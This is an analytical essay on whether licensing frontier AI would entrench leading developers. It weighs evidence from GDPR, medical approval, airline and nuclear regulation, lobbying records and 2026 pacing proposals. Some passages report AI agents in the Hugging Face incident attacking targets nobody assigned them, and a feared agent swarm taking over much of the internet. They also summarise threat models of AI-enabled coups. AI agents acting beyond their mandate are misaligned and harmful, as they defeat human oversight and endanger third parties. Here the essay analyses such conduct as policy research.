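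Most websites rely on outside vendors to place advertisements, measure traffic or load content. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, gave two reasons why a privacy law might favour the largest vendors. Large vendors have more resources for compliance and may seem to websites to have better products. The final paper, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, covers the vendors of more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, these websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15 per cent. But the websites were more likely to keep their largest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17 per cent.

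Concentration can rise even when every vendor loses business. Suppose one large vendor serves 100 websites and ten small vendors serve 10 each. If the large vendor loses 5 websites and the small ones lose 25 between them, the total falls by 15 per cent, from 200 to 170. But the large vendor's share rises from 50 to 56 per cent.

The increase came mainly from vendors that use personal data, as one would expect if the law caused it. In an earlier version of the paper, Johnson and colleagues found that vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained share. They attributed the change to websites' choices rather than visitors' behaviour.

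The 15 per cent figure covers only the first week, and the effect may not have lasted. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) summarises the research as finding a temporary fall in vendor use. Concentration would have fallen again if websites later went back to their small vendors, but not if they added more Google tools instead.

### The apps that disappeared

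Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent. The researchers estimate that in the long run this would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about 32 per cent.

The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3.3 per cent of usage, so few people would have missed them. The fall in new apps matters more, because developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed, so a costly law can deter apps that would have done well. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, almost as much as the number of new apps overall, so the apps that were never launched probably included many that would have succeeded.

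Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think that Google itself removed many of the old apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and in 2018 it began removing those that didn't. On one day that March, well before the GDPR took effect, its store lost more than 116,000 apps. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, saw no similar drop. Its store lost about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect, but it had been shrinking at a similar rate before.

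It is hard to tell whether the GDPR caused apps to disappear, because the study by Janßen and colleagues has no good control group. Within a year of the law taking effect, 42.1 per cent of apps by EU developers had disappeared, but so had between 37.7 and 50 per cent of apps by developers in six other countries, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but the figures would look the same if Google had removed old apps worldwide.

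They also found that apps asking for sensitive information were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter, which suggests that privacy law had an effect. But the Oxford researchers point out that Google was also removing apps that collected such information without a privacy policy.

The evidence on new apps is better, because new apps in Apple's store also fell by about half, which a purge by Google can't explain. But some of the fall came before the GDPR took effect, perhaps because developers were preparing for the law or because the app boom was ending. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. This probably understates the effect, because it leaves out developers who had given up altogether, but it is far less than half.

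### Fewer deals for European start-ups

A law can also reduce competition by discouraging investors. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from 2014 to 2019. They subtracted the American change from the European one to remove the effect of anything that influenced both markets equally. By this measure, the GDPR reduced monthly deals in the EU by 26.1 per cent. First rounds of funding, which help a company get started, fell by 17.8 per cent. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the fall was 30.3 per cent for companies up to three years old.

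Comparing the EU with the United States can exaggerate the EU's loss of investment. If an investor backs a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, the EU loses one deal and the United States gains one, so the gap widens by two. Jia and colleagues found a similar fall when they compared the EU with other countries, which makes this less of a concern. But some of the money may have moved abroad instead of disappearing.

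Uncertainty seems to have mattered as well as the cost of compliance. When the law took effect, nobody knew exactly what regulators would accept, and the effect was largest in the first six months. A later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63 per cent. Deals led by EU investors fell by 12.98 per cent, but that could have been due to chance. American investors offset part of the decline by joining more deals led by Europeans, who presumably found it easier to judge whether a company was complying.

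Neither study measures market shares, so they show that fewer young companies got funding but not whether large companies gained customers. Jia and colleagues also warn against applying the results even to other privacy laws. California's lets companies collect data by default unless the customer objects, while the GDPR generally requires consent first. They add that each country may be tempted to keep its rules lax to attract investment, even if every country would be better off with stricter ones. Countries regulating AI could face the same temptation.

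### Which drugs and devices wait longest

Approval before sale is closer to what critics of AI licensing have in mind. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, the US medicines regulator, has explained how its reviews can favour established drug makers even without regulatory capture. Approving a harmful drug would badly damage the agency's reputation, so its reviewers look for reassurance, which a company can more easily provide if its earlier drugs turned out to be safe. Patients also push hardest for a drug when they have no other treatment, so the first drugs for a disease tend to be approved faster than later ones. This protects the companies that made the first ones.

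*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, accepts that companies with more products are likely to wait less for approval and need less evidence to get it. If so, stopping AI companies from lobbying their regulator would not remove all of the advantage that companies with more products have. But experienced companies may submit better applications, so a shorter wait isn't proof of favouritism.

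Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found the opposite pattern for high-risk medical devices such as coronary stents. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers approvals from 1977 to 2007, the first device in each new category took 34 per cent, or 7.2 months, longer to get approval than the next one. That implies waits of about 28 months for the first device and 21 for the second. The trade publication Fierce Biotech reported that the delay added about $6.7 million to the $94 million average cost of bringing such a device to market.

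This counts against the simple claim that approval protects the first company to enter a market. Suppose the follower applies a year after the pioneer. If both waited 21 months for approval, the pioneer would have the market to itself for a year, but the pioneer's extra delay cuts that to less than five months. In an online discussion hosted by IGERT, a US programme for training researchers, Stern said that approval shortens a device pioneer's time alone on the market but lengthens a drug pioneer's.

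Procedure contributed more to the delay than the technology's novelty, which had little effect. Approval times for later devices fell by about 40 per cent once the agency had made clear what an application should contain. In effect, the pioneer bore the delay while the FDA learned how to review that kind of device, and its competitors benefited. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* quotes Stern as explaining that drugs differ because they are "a relatively homogeneous category of products" with decades of regulation behind them.

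An approval requirement might therefore weaken the leading AI companies if they were always the first to submit a new kind of model. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months, so a leader that waited seven months longer than its followers could lose its whole lead. But the regulator might instead treat a newcomer with an unusual method as the pioneer and quickly approve the leading companies' more familiar models. Fierce Biotech reported that the delay deterred smaller device makers, so large companies can still benefit from a system that makes pioneers wait.

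*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) examines what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some types of medical device but not others. Companies developed more and better technologies in the affected types than in the rest, and the increase was particularly strong among small and inexperienced firms. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours deregulation, concludes from the same research that looser rules can also make products safer.

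This is good evidence that approval costs keep small firms out, because it compares similar products under different rules. But the FDA presumably relaxed its rules where it expected the least danger, so the results don't show what would happen if it relaxed them for the riskiest devices. Those devices are a better comparison for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

### Can subsidies solve the problem for AI?

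*Certified Safe* bases its scheme for AI mainly on how the US government certifies new types of aircraft. A developer planning a large training run would need permission before starting. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and on experiments to show that the model met them. The developer could release the model only after the model passed.

The proposal divides its difficulties into "shallow" ones, which have fairly clear solutions, and "deep" ones, which don't. It counts the burden on small and new companies as shallow. A high compute threshold would exempt most of them, and the government could subsidise the rest, perhaps with fees from all applicants. The FDA already gets slightly more than half of its $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety from such fees. Fees also give a regulator a reason to please the companies that pay them,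 so the proposal warns about capture. The proposal counts delay and cost for the whole industry as a deep problem, because no AI company's lead lasts more than a year.

Subsidies seem unlikely to remove the whole burden on newcomers. They can pay for tests and lawyers, but they can't give a new company the track record that leads reviewers to trust an established one. They could also cover a newcomer's salaries during a long review, but that would cost much more than the paperwork, and customers might still go elsewhere.

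Falling training costs raise another problem. *Certified Safe* estimates that training a model as capable as one at the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold cost more than $150 million in 2024 and will cost $1 million by 2028. If the regulator lowered the threshold to keep covering such models, the $20 million compliance cost used in earlier examples would be 20 times the cost of training. *Certified Safe* counts the choice of threshold as a deep problem, but a solution to it could easily place a heavy burden on newcomers.

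Aircraft certification is a mixed precedent. It has coincided with a very good safety record, but Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners. The cost of designing an airliner and building a factory for it probably explains more of their dominance than certification does.

### Airlines before 1978

The Civil Aeronautics Board is the clearest example of a regulator keeping competitors out. From 1938 to 1978 it decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. According to a Townhall column about AI regulation, the board never approved a new trunk carrier (a large airline flying the main long-distance routes) in those 40 years. The columnist credits nearly all of the text to Anthropic's Claude, but this part is a standard account of the board. The board did license smaller local airlines but largely kept them off the main routes.

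An applicant had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required its service, so being safe wasn't enough. Existing airlines could object that a route already had plenty of seats, and the board often agreed. A separate agency regulated safety and continued to do so after deregulation.

Airlines that flew only within one state didn't need permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board. In California and Texas, they often charged much less than licensed airlines did for flights of similar length on similar aircraft. Those similarities make the comparison useful, although the intrastate airlines also had lower costs because they tended to fly busy routes in good weather.

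After Congress began to remove the controls in 1978, new airlines entered the market and inflation-adjusted fares fell. Fares had already been falling, partly because aircraft had improved, so deregulation doesn't explain the whole decline. Many of the new airlines soon went bankrupt or merged with older ones. Four companies now carry most domestic passengers, although one of them, Southwest, began as an intrastate airline in Texas. Licensing had kept competitors out, but removing it didn't produce a market with many large airlines, because size brings other advantages, such as control of busy hub airports.

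The airline case is a strong warning against letting an AI regulator decide how many developers the country needs. It is much less relevant to a licence that any developer can get by meeting a published safety standard. Licensing only projects "in the national interest" would resemble the airline system, because officials could refuse a safe developer on the ground that the country already had enough.

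### Nuclear power

Strict licensing has also coincided with very little building of nuclear reactors in the United States. *Certified Safe* gives nuclear power as an example of approval regulation holding back an industry, but acknowledges in a note that regulation may not be the only cause of the decline and that the general stagnation of electricity generation may also have contributed. Companies have less reason to build any kind of power station when electricity use is barely growing. A reactor also costs billions of dollars and takes many years to build, so few companies would build one even if the licence were free.

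It is hard to separate the cost of licensing a reactor from the cost of building it, because delay adds to both. If a company has borrowed $5 billion at 7 per cent interest, waiting a year for a licensing decision costs it $350 million. That would appear in the accounts as a finance cost even though the regulator caused it, and so would the interest from a year lost to faulty concrete. To measure the effect of licensing, researchers would need to compare similar reactors under different rules, which is hard to do across countries because labour costs, finance and experience differ.

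The same confusion could arise with AI. A developer waiting for approval might have to keep paying for a data centre whose chips were losing value. But it could use the chips for other work in the meantime, whereas a half-built reactor has no other use.

### How close these cases are to frontier AI

The table compares the cases on four features. The assessments are rough, and the fixed-costs column covers only costs that the rule itself imposed.

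| Case | Fixed cost relative to revenue | Small firms exempt? | Technical change | Catastrophic harm at stake? | Bearing on AI licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | High for small apps, low for Google | Mostly not | Fast | No | Strong for broad AI rules, weak for high thresholds |
| Drugs | High, especially for a first product | No | Moderate | Sometimes many deaths | Moderate |
| High-risk devices | High for small makers | No | Moderate | Seldom beyond the patients treated | Moderate |
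| Airline licences | Less important than outright refusal | Intrastate airlines only | Moderate | No | Strong for discretionary limits on entry, weak for safety standards |
| Nuclear reactors | Probably high, but hard to separate from construction | No | Slow | Yes | Weak |
| Frontier AI | Low for leaders, higher near a threshold | Largely, under most current laws and bills | Very fast | Possibly | |

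The GDPR studies are the most relevant to rules that apply to nearly every AI company, such as the EU's duty to document general-purpose models, which also covers models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Vague duties would probably do more damage than clear ones, because investors avoid risks they can't estimate. But the GDPR studies are weak evidence against the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act, because an app developer with a few thousand euros of revenue is very different from a laboratory that spends $1 billion on AI.

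Devices are a better guide to what would happen if each AI model needed approval, because in both industries a company has to spend a great deal on one product before it knows whether the regulator will approve it. A delay would matter more in AI, because a device that is seven months late is probably still worth selling, while an AI model might be out of date. The device evidence also suggests a fairly cheap remedy, which is for the regulator to publish clear application requirements as soon as it has reviewed the first model of a new kind.

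A country should be willing to lose more competition when the harm a rule prevents is catastrophic, though the size of the harm doesn't change how much competition the rule removes. Nuclear power is the closest case in that respect, but it is also the case where the effect of licensing is hardest to identify. Drugs are a better-documented case of a rule that followed a disaster. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poison found in antifreeze killed more than 100 Americans, and a year later Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Inspectors were able to track down all the medicine that people hadn't yet taken. Nobody could recover every copy of a dangerous open-weight model, so the argument for checking before release is stronger for such a model than it was for medicines.

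## Have leading AI companies shaped the rules in their own favour?

Critics accuse the leading AI companies of seeking the kind of protection that the Civil Aeronautics Board gave established airlines for 40 years. Often their only evidence is that a chief executive has asked for regulation. To make a convincing case, critics need to show that the company sought the rule, changed what it requires, and gained relative to its rivals as a result.

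Endorsing a bill or winning an amendment doesn't prove that a company shaped the rules in its own favour, because the bill might have passed anyway and the amendment might help smaller rivals just as much. Companies can also gain from blocking a rule, so any test of their influence has to include bills that failed. Lobbying that weakens a law equally for every developer may still be regulatory capture, because the industry benefits at the public's expense, but it doesn't give the leading companies the entrenched position that critics of licensing fear.

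Many experts have worried more about weak rules than about strict ones that shut out newcomers. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about the industry's influence in the United States. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, or steering politicians towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, for example by funding their research, and nine mentioned control of the information that officials receive. The experts mainly feared that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. The study can't show how much any of these channels changed a law, because it records only what the experts believed.

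### Lobbying in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany

In 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, its language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. Time magazine, which published the paper in June 2023, found that the European Parliament's version of the AI Act reflected several of OpenAI's requests. In particular, it did not classify all general-purpose models as high-risk, a label that would have brought heavier duties. Google and Microsoft had asked for much the same. In May 2023, about a week after he proposed licences to the US Senate, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days.

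Challengers lobbied too. In late 2023, the French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha argued against binding rules for general-purpose models, and their governments supported them. The final EU AI Act kept the binding rules but exempted open-source models below the systemic-risk level from some documentation requirements, which helped companies like Mistral.

California's SB 1047 was a clearer test of what the leading companies wanted, because it was much stricter than the laws that followed. Introduced in 2024, it would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and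 the power to sue developers before any harm had occurred, among other changes. Legislators made many of these changes, and Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones could also be dangerous.

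Leading developers' opposition to SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with the simple view that they want strict rules to keep newcomers out. The bill's cost threshold would have exempted nearly every start-up. The leaders may have preferred a federal licence to a state law that exposed them to lawsuits, but OpenAI wasn't pressing for a federal licence by then either. By 2025 it was proposing that any federal requirements be voluntary, according to *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025).

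Anthropic took a different position when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in June 2025. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" and instead proposed a federal transparency standard that would require developers to publish how they tested for and reduced national security and other risks. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported that he acknowledged Anthropic already did this and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies. The rule would therefore have placed little extra burden on the leading companies.

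Brennan and colleagues saw a risk that such a standard would replace stricter state laws. They pointed to Washington state, where Microsoft supported a facial recognition law with optional audits while campaigners called for a ban on police use. A company can benefit greatly from a weak law if it prevents a stricter one from passing. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would override some state laws in this way, but Amodei no longer wants that. In November 2026 he wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

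Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before it became law. OpenAI had asked the state to count companies as compliant if they followed European or federal commitments instead. In October, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere. He may well be right, but a rule that a company sincerely supports can still hurt its rivals.

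SB 53 probably does little harm to start-ups, because its main extra duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, reports that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the cost of compliance. They might still bear that cost if, for example, large customers demanded the same safety documents from every supplier.

The best evidence that lobbying changed a law comes from New York. In June 2025 the legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. AI companies and investors pressed Governor Kathy Hochul for changes. The version she agreed to that December dropped the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and copied much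 of California's law. Hochul may also have had her own reasons for wanting to match California.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies, investors and executives funded opposing campaigns in the 2026 elections. A political committee called Leading the Future raised about $125 million in 2025, with Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, among its largest donors. It wanted a single, light national framework instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta funded its own committees for state races. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

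Brockman's donation was personal, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI officially opposed state rules. But most of the money came from people and companies that wanted fewer rules. If the leaders had agreed to use regulation to shut out newcomers, they probably wouldn't have paid to defeat its supporters.

### Two companies change their requests

Both leading developers asked for stronger rules in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei explained why Anthropic now wanted more than the transparency laws it had supported in California, New York and Illinois. The Decoder reports that he wanted qualified third parties to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Under his proposal, an agency could block or withdraw a model that failed. This amounts to approval regulation, and he compared it to aircraft certification.

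OpenAI changed its position more abruptly. It called for mandatory rules on 9 September, seven weeks after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026). It also backed parts of the FRONTIER Act. In three and a half years, OpenAI had proposed a licence, opposed a state safety law, and asked for voluntary federal rules, then mandatory ones. The last change could reflect real alarm, a wish to replace state laws with a single federal one, or both.

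Employees had moved first, when more than 1,200 people at the leading developers, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. According to The AI Daily Brief, they argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed the statement.

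### Amodei's plan to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September), Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for acting. AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since roughly that summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could attack targets nobody had given them. He feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Slowing down would give researchers time to study current models, which he considered far more informative than the weak models of 2023. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

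Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators such as METR permanent, employee-like access to check safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately and called on governments to require it of the other developers. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, and *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes him as asking for an antitrust waiver. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* lists four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

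The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as writing that the most effective method for the second step would be "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", including those unwilling to cooperate.

Altman agreed the same day. He wrote that OpenAI's leaders had been discussing the subject for weeks, and said of independent evaluators, "we will do the same". Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

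*The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), an analysis in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, said that three fierce rivals agreeing in a day on how fast to improve their products looked like a cartel. But it treated the first step, admitting evaluators, as a credible signal because it costs money and exposes secrets. It was more suspicious of the other two steps, which would also bind Anthropic's competitors. This distinction is useful but a little too neat, since Amodei wanted the law to make competitors admit evaluators too. A team of evaluators is another fixed cost, so its effect on newcomers would depend on who counted as a frontier developer.

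### David Sacks's reply

Sacks, who by then chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, answered on 13 September. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes his post. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, since their companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He saw no need to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or to send evaluators into companies that trailed them. He added that caution was already good business, because a company that caused a damaging cyberattack would face enormous lawsuits. If the two leaders didn't slow down by themselves, he said, everyone would know that the plan was "another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

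The standard reply is that a company that slows down alone gets overtaken. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose that two developers each value racing while the other slows down at 4, slowing down together at 3, racing together at 2 and slowing down alone at 1. Whatever the other does, each gets one more by racing. Both therefore race and get 2, although they would each get 3 if both slowed down.

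This explains why a developer might sincerely want a rule that binds its rival. But two petrol stations that want to keep prices high face the same problem, because each is tempted to undercut the other. Slower AI development might make the public safer, while expensive petrol only costs drivers money, so the two agreements deserve different treatment. An outsider can't tell from the companies' payoffs which kind of agreement they are asking for. A pacing rule could also both reduce risk and spare the leaders an expensive race.

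Sacks's argument is stronger for companies far behind the frontier, because a leader could slow down a little and still stay ahead of them. A close rival, however, could overtake it. Devor, in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*, cites a Bloomberg report that Altman had told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down but worried that competitors wouldn't coordinate. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down would raise the antitrust problem that Sacks dismissed. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that directors would have to consider their duties to shareholders.

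Events since then partly support Sacks. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is more than a third of a four-month lead, so this was a large sacrifice if its rivals kept going. The delay also shows that a company can slow down for a while without a waiver or a law. Amodei described his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would keep them in place if OpenAI pulled ahead.

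President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times accusing Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

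### Who pays the evaluators

Sacks also wrote that METR was not independent, because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative says that METR is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. METR says it depends on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits.

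Both accounts could be true. A grant from a body whose co-founder later joined Anthropic doesn't give Anthropic control of METR's findings, but most regulators would expect an inspector to disclose such a connection. METR's dependence on companies' invitations may matter more. METR admits that this affected some of the wording of its report on OpenAI, where the alleged family connection was irrelevant.

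The American Conservative also says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, Accenture could lose about $200 million a year by upsetting its client, which would be a much more direct conflict of interest than METR's.

Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest might be powerless. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish a critical report, but it can't fine Anthropic or stop a training run. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the companies for letting evaluators in but says they haven't provided the full employee-like access they promised, partly because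 they want to protect trade secrets.

Karpf objects more to Amodei's conflict of interest than to his motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be fully aligned. This is a good reason for somebody else to write the rules, and by November Amodei agreed that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

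### The proposals of November

Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would apply only to frontier companies. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test their models, and regulators could block a model's training, release or internal use. Amodei also wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they had obeyed the law. This contradicts Sacks's claim that the leading companies wanted official approval to replace product liability.

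The most unusual proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to develop its successor, except for safety work. Its effect on competition depends on which model the new one is compared with. If it is compared with the company's own previous model, a rival four months behind the leader would also have to wait, and would still be four months behind afterward. If it is compared with the best model any company has, only the leader would have to wait, and a 90-day delay could cut its lead from four months to about one month.

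Some critics thought the plan was much too weak. Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence outright, replied that "Laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### Companies that gain from fewer rules

Opponents of regulation have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of organisations run their own models than if everyone rents access from a few developers with large bargaining power. Michael Parekh (2026), a technology analyst, says Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have been on opposite sides over China and open-source AI all year. Cloud companies can charge for running open-weight models they didn't pay to train. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz own shares in start-ups that would have to pay more if free models disappeared.

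Nvidia and venture capital firms also have interests in how AI is regulated. Those interests don't make their arguments wrong, but officials who distrust the advice of leading developers can't get neutral advice by turning to these companies instead.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has long supported tight controls on chip exports to China, but in December 2025 the Trump administration sided with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there. Export controls are the rule most likely to help Anthropic at a rival's expense, because they have probably held back DeepSeek and Moonshot. But both the Biden and Trump administrations had their own national security reasons for the controls, so Anthropic's support doesn't show that it caused them.

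### The test applied to each rule

| Rule | Did leading developers seek it? | Did they change it? | Did they gain relative to rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, several wanted it lighter | Probably, by keeping general-purpose models out of the high-risk class | No good evidence; open-source challengers also won exemptions |
| SB 1047 | No, most opposed it | Yes, Anthropic obtained amendments | No, since the veto spared nearly everyone |
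| SB 53 | Anthropic did | Unclear | Little, if at all |
| RAISE Act | They mainly sought a weaker version | Probably, with help from investors | Little, if at all |
| FRONTIER Act | OpenAI backed parts of it | Unclear | Probably not from its costs, which fall mostly on the leaders |
| Pacing rules | Anthropic and OpenAI did | No law has passed yet | Depends on the thresholds and the waiting period |
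| Chip export controls | Anthropic did | Unclear, and it lost on the H200 | Probably, over Chinese developers |

No rule clearly passes all three parts of the test. The RAISE Act comes closest to ordinary regulatory capture, but the industry got a weaker law, which doesn't shut out newcomers. The export controls come closest to protecting leaders from a challenger, but evidence is missing on whether Anthropic influenced them. The pacing rules most need watching, because the two leading developers have asked for them and Congress hasn't yet decided whom they would cover.

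Much of the uncertainty in the middle column comes from poor records. American lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but need not include the wording it asked for. Time could trace OpenAI's influence on the EU Act because it obtained the company's written requests and compared them with the text. Researchers could do the same for the FRONTIER Act if Congress published the comments companies sent on its drafts.

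## How market concentration could become political power

Up to 2026, AI companies influenced laws by lobbying legislators, who could still refuse them. Some researchers expect more capable AI to change that. They fear that the few people who control the best systems could get so far ahead that courts, voters and rivals could no longer restrain them. Much of the case against licensing depends on how likely this is. If governments could restrain three frontier developers as easily as thirty, entrenching the three would mainly raise prices and reduce choice.

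A company would have to get through four stages to turn a strong market position into unchecked political power. First, it would need AI much more capable than anyone else's. Second, the company, or a few people inside it, would have to keep others from using that AI. Third, they would have to use it to replace people whose cooperation they now need, such as engineers, civil servants and soldiers. Finally, they would have to take over the institutions that could stop them, or make those institutions irrelevant.

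### A lead that only a few people can use

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar expect the number of frontier developers to shrink because costs are rising, AI may start to speed up its own development, and a government might merge all the developers into one secure project. They also give reasons to expect more developers, which they consider weaker overall. More than twenty groups have trained very expensive models since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. Followers can also catch up cheaply, thieves may spread the best models, and profits attract newcomers.

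A small lead could become a large one if AI took over AI research completely. One researcher, Davidson, estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would then bring three years' worth of progress, at the recent pace, in four months. In that case, a rival four months behind, as the best open-weight models were in May 2026, would temporarily be three years behind in capability. That is roughly the gap between ChatGPT and GPT-2, a much cruder model that OpenAI released about three years earlier.

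Companies also have their own models before customers do. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. That three-month delay mattered little at the time, but if AI progress were nine times as fast, the same delay would equal more than two years of progress at the 2024 pace.

A chief executive might limit the company's best model to a few colleagues on security grounds while keeping unmonitored access for himself. Many employees now need access to do their jobs, which protects against this, but that protection would disappear if AI did the research instead.

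### Howard's argument about full access

Jeremy Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing would itself create a dangerous gap in access. He was replying to a proposal by Anderljung and colleagues for safety standards and possible licences. Howard compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that it will never cause harm. He concluded that a regulator that insists on safety has to keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot.

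Somebody with the full model can retrain it for a new purpose, study its internal workings, change its parameters and remove its safeguards, while a chatbot user can do very little of this. The company that developed the model also knows more about it than anyone else, including the government that is supposed to regulate the company, and can use the model to build the next one. If most people got their information through that model, the company could influence what they believed.

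Howard argues that if AI turns out to be useful but not overwhelmingly powerful, licensing would protect some established companies unnecessarily, which he thinks society could live with. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, he argues, the same law would leave it in the hands of a few organisations. People who want power would then try to run those organisations or join the licensing board, which he thinks could become the most powerful group in the world. This is a serious problem for supporters of licensing, because their case is also strongest if AI becomes that powerful.

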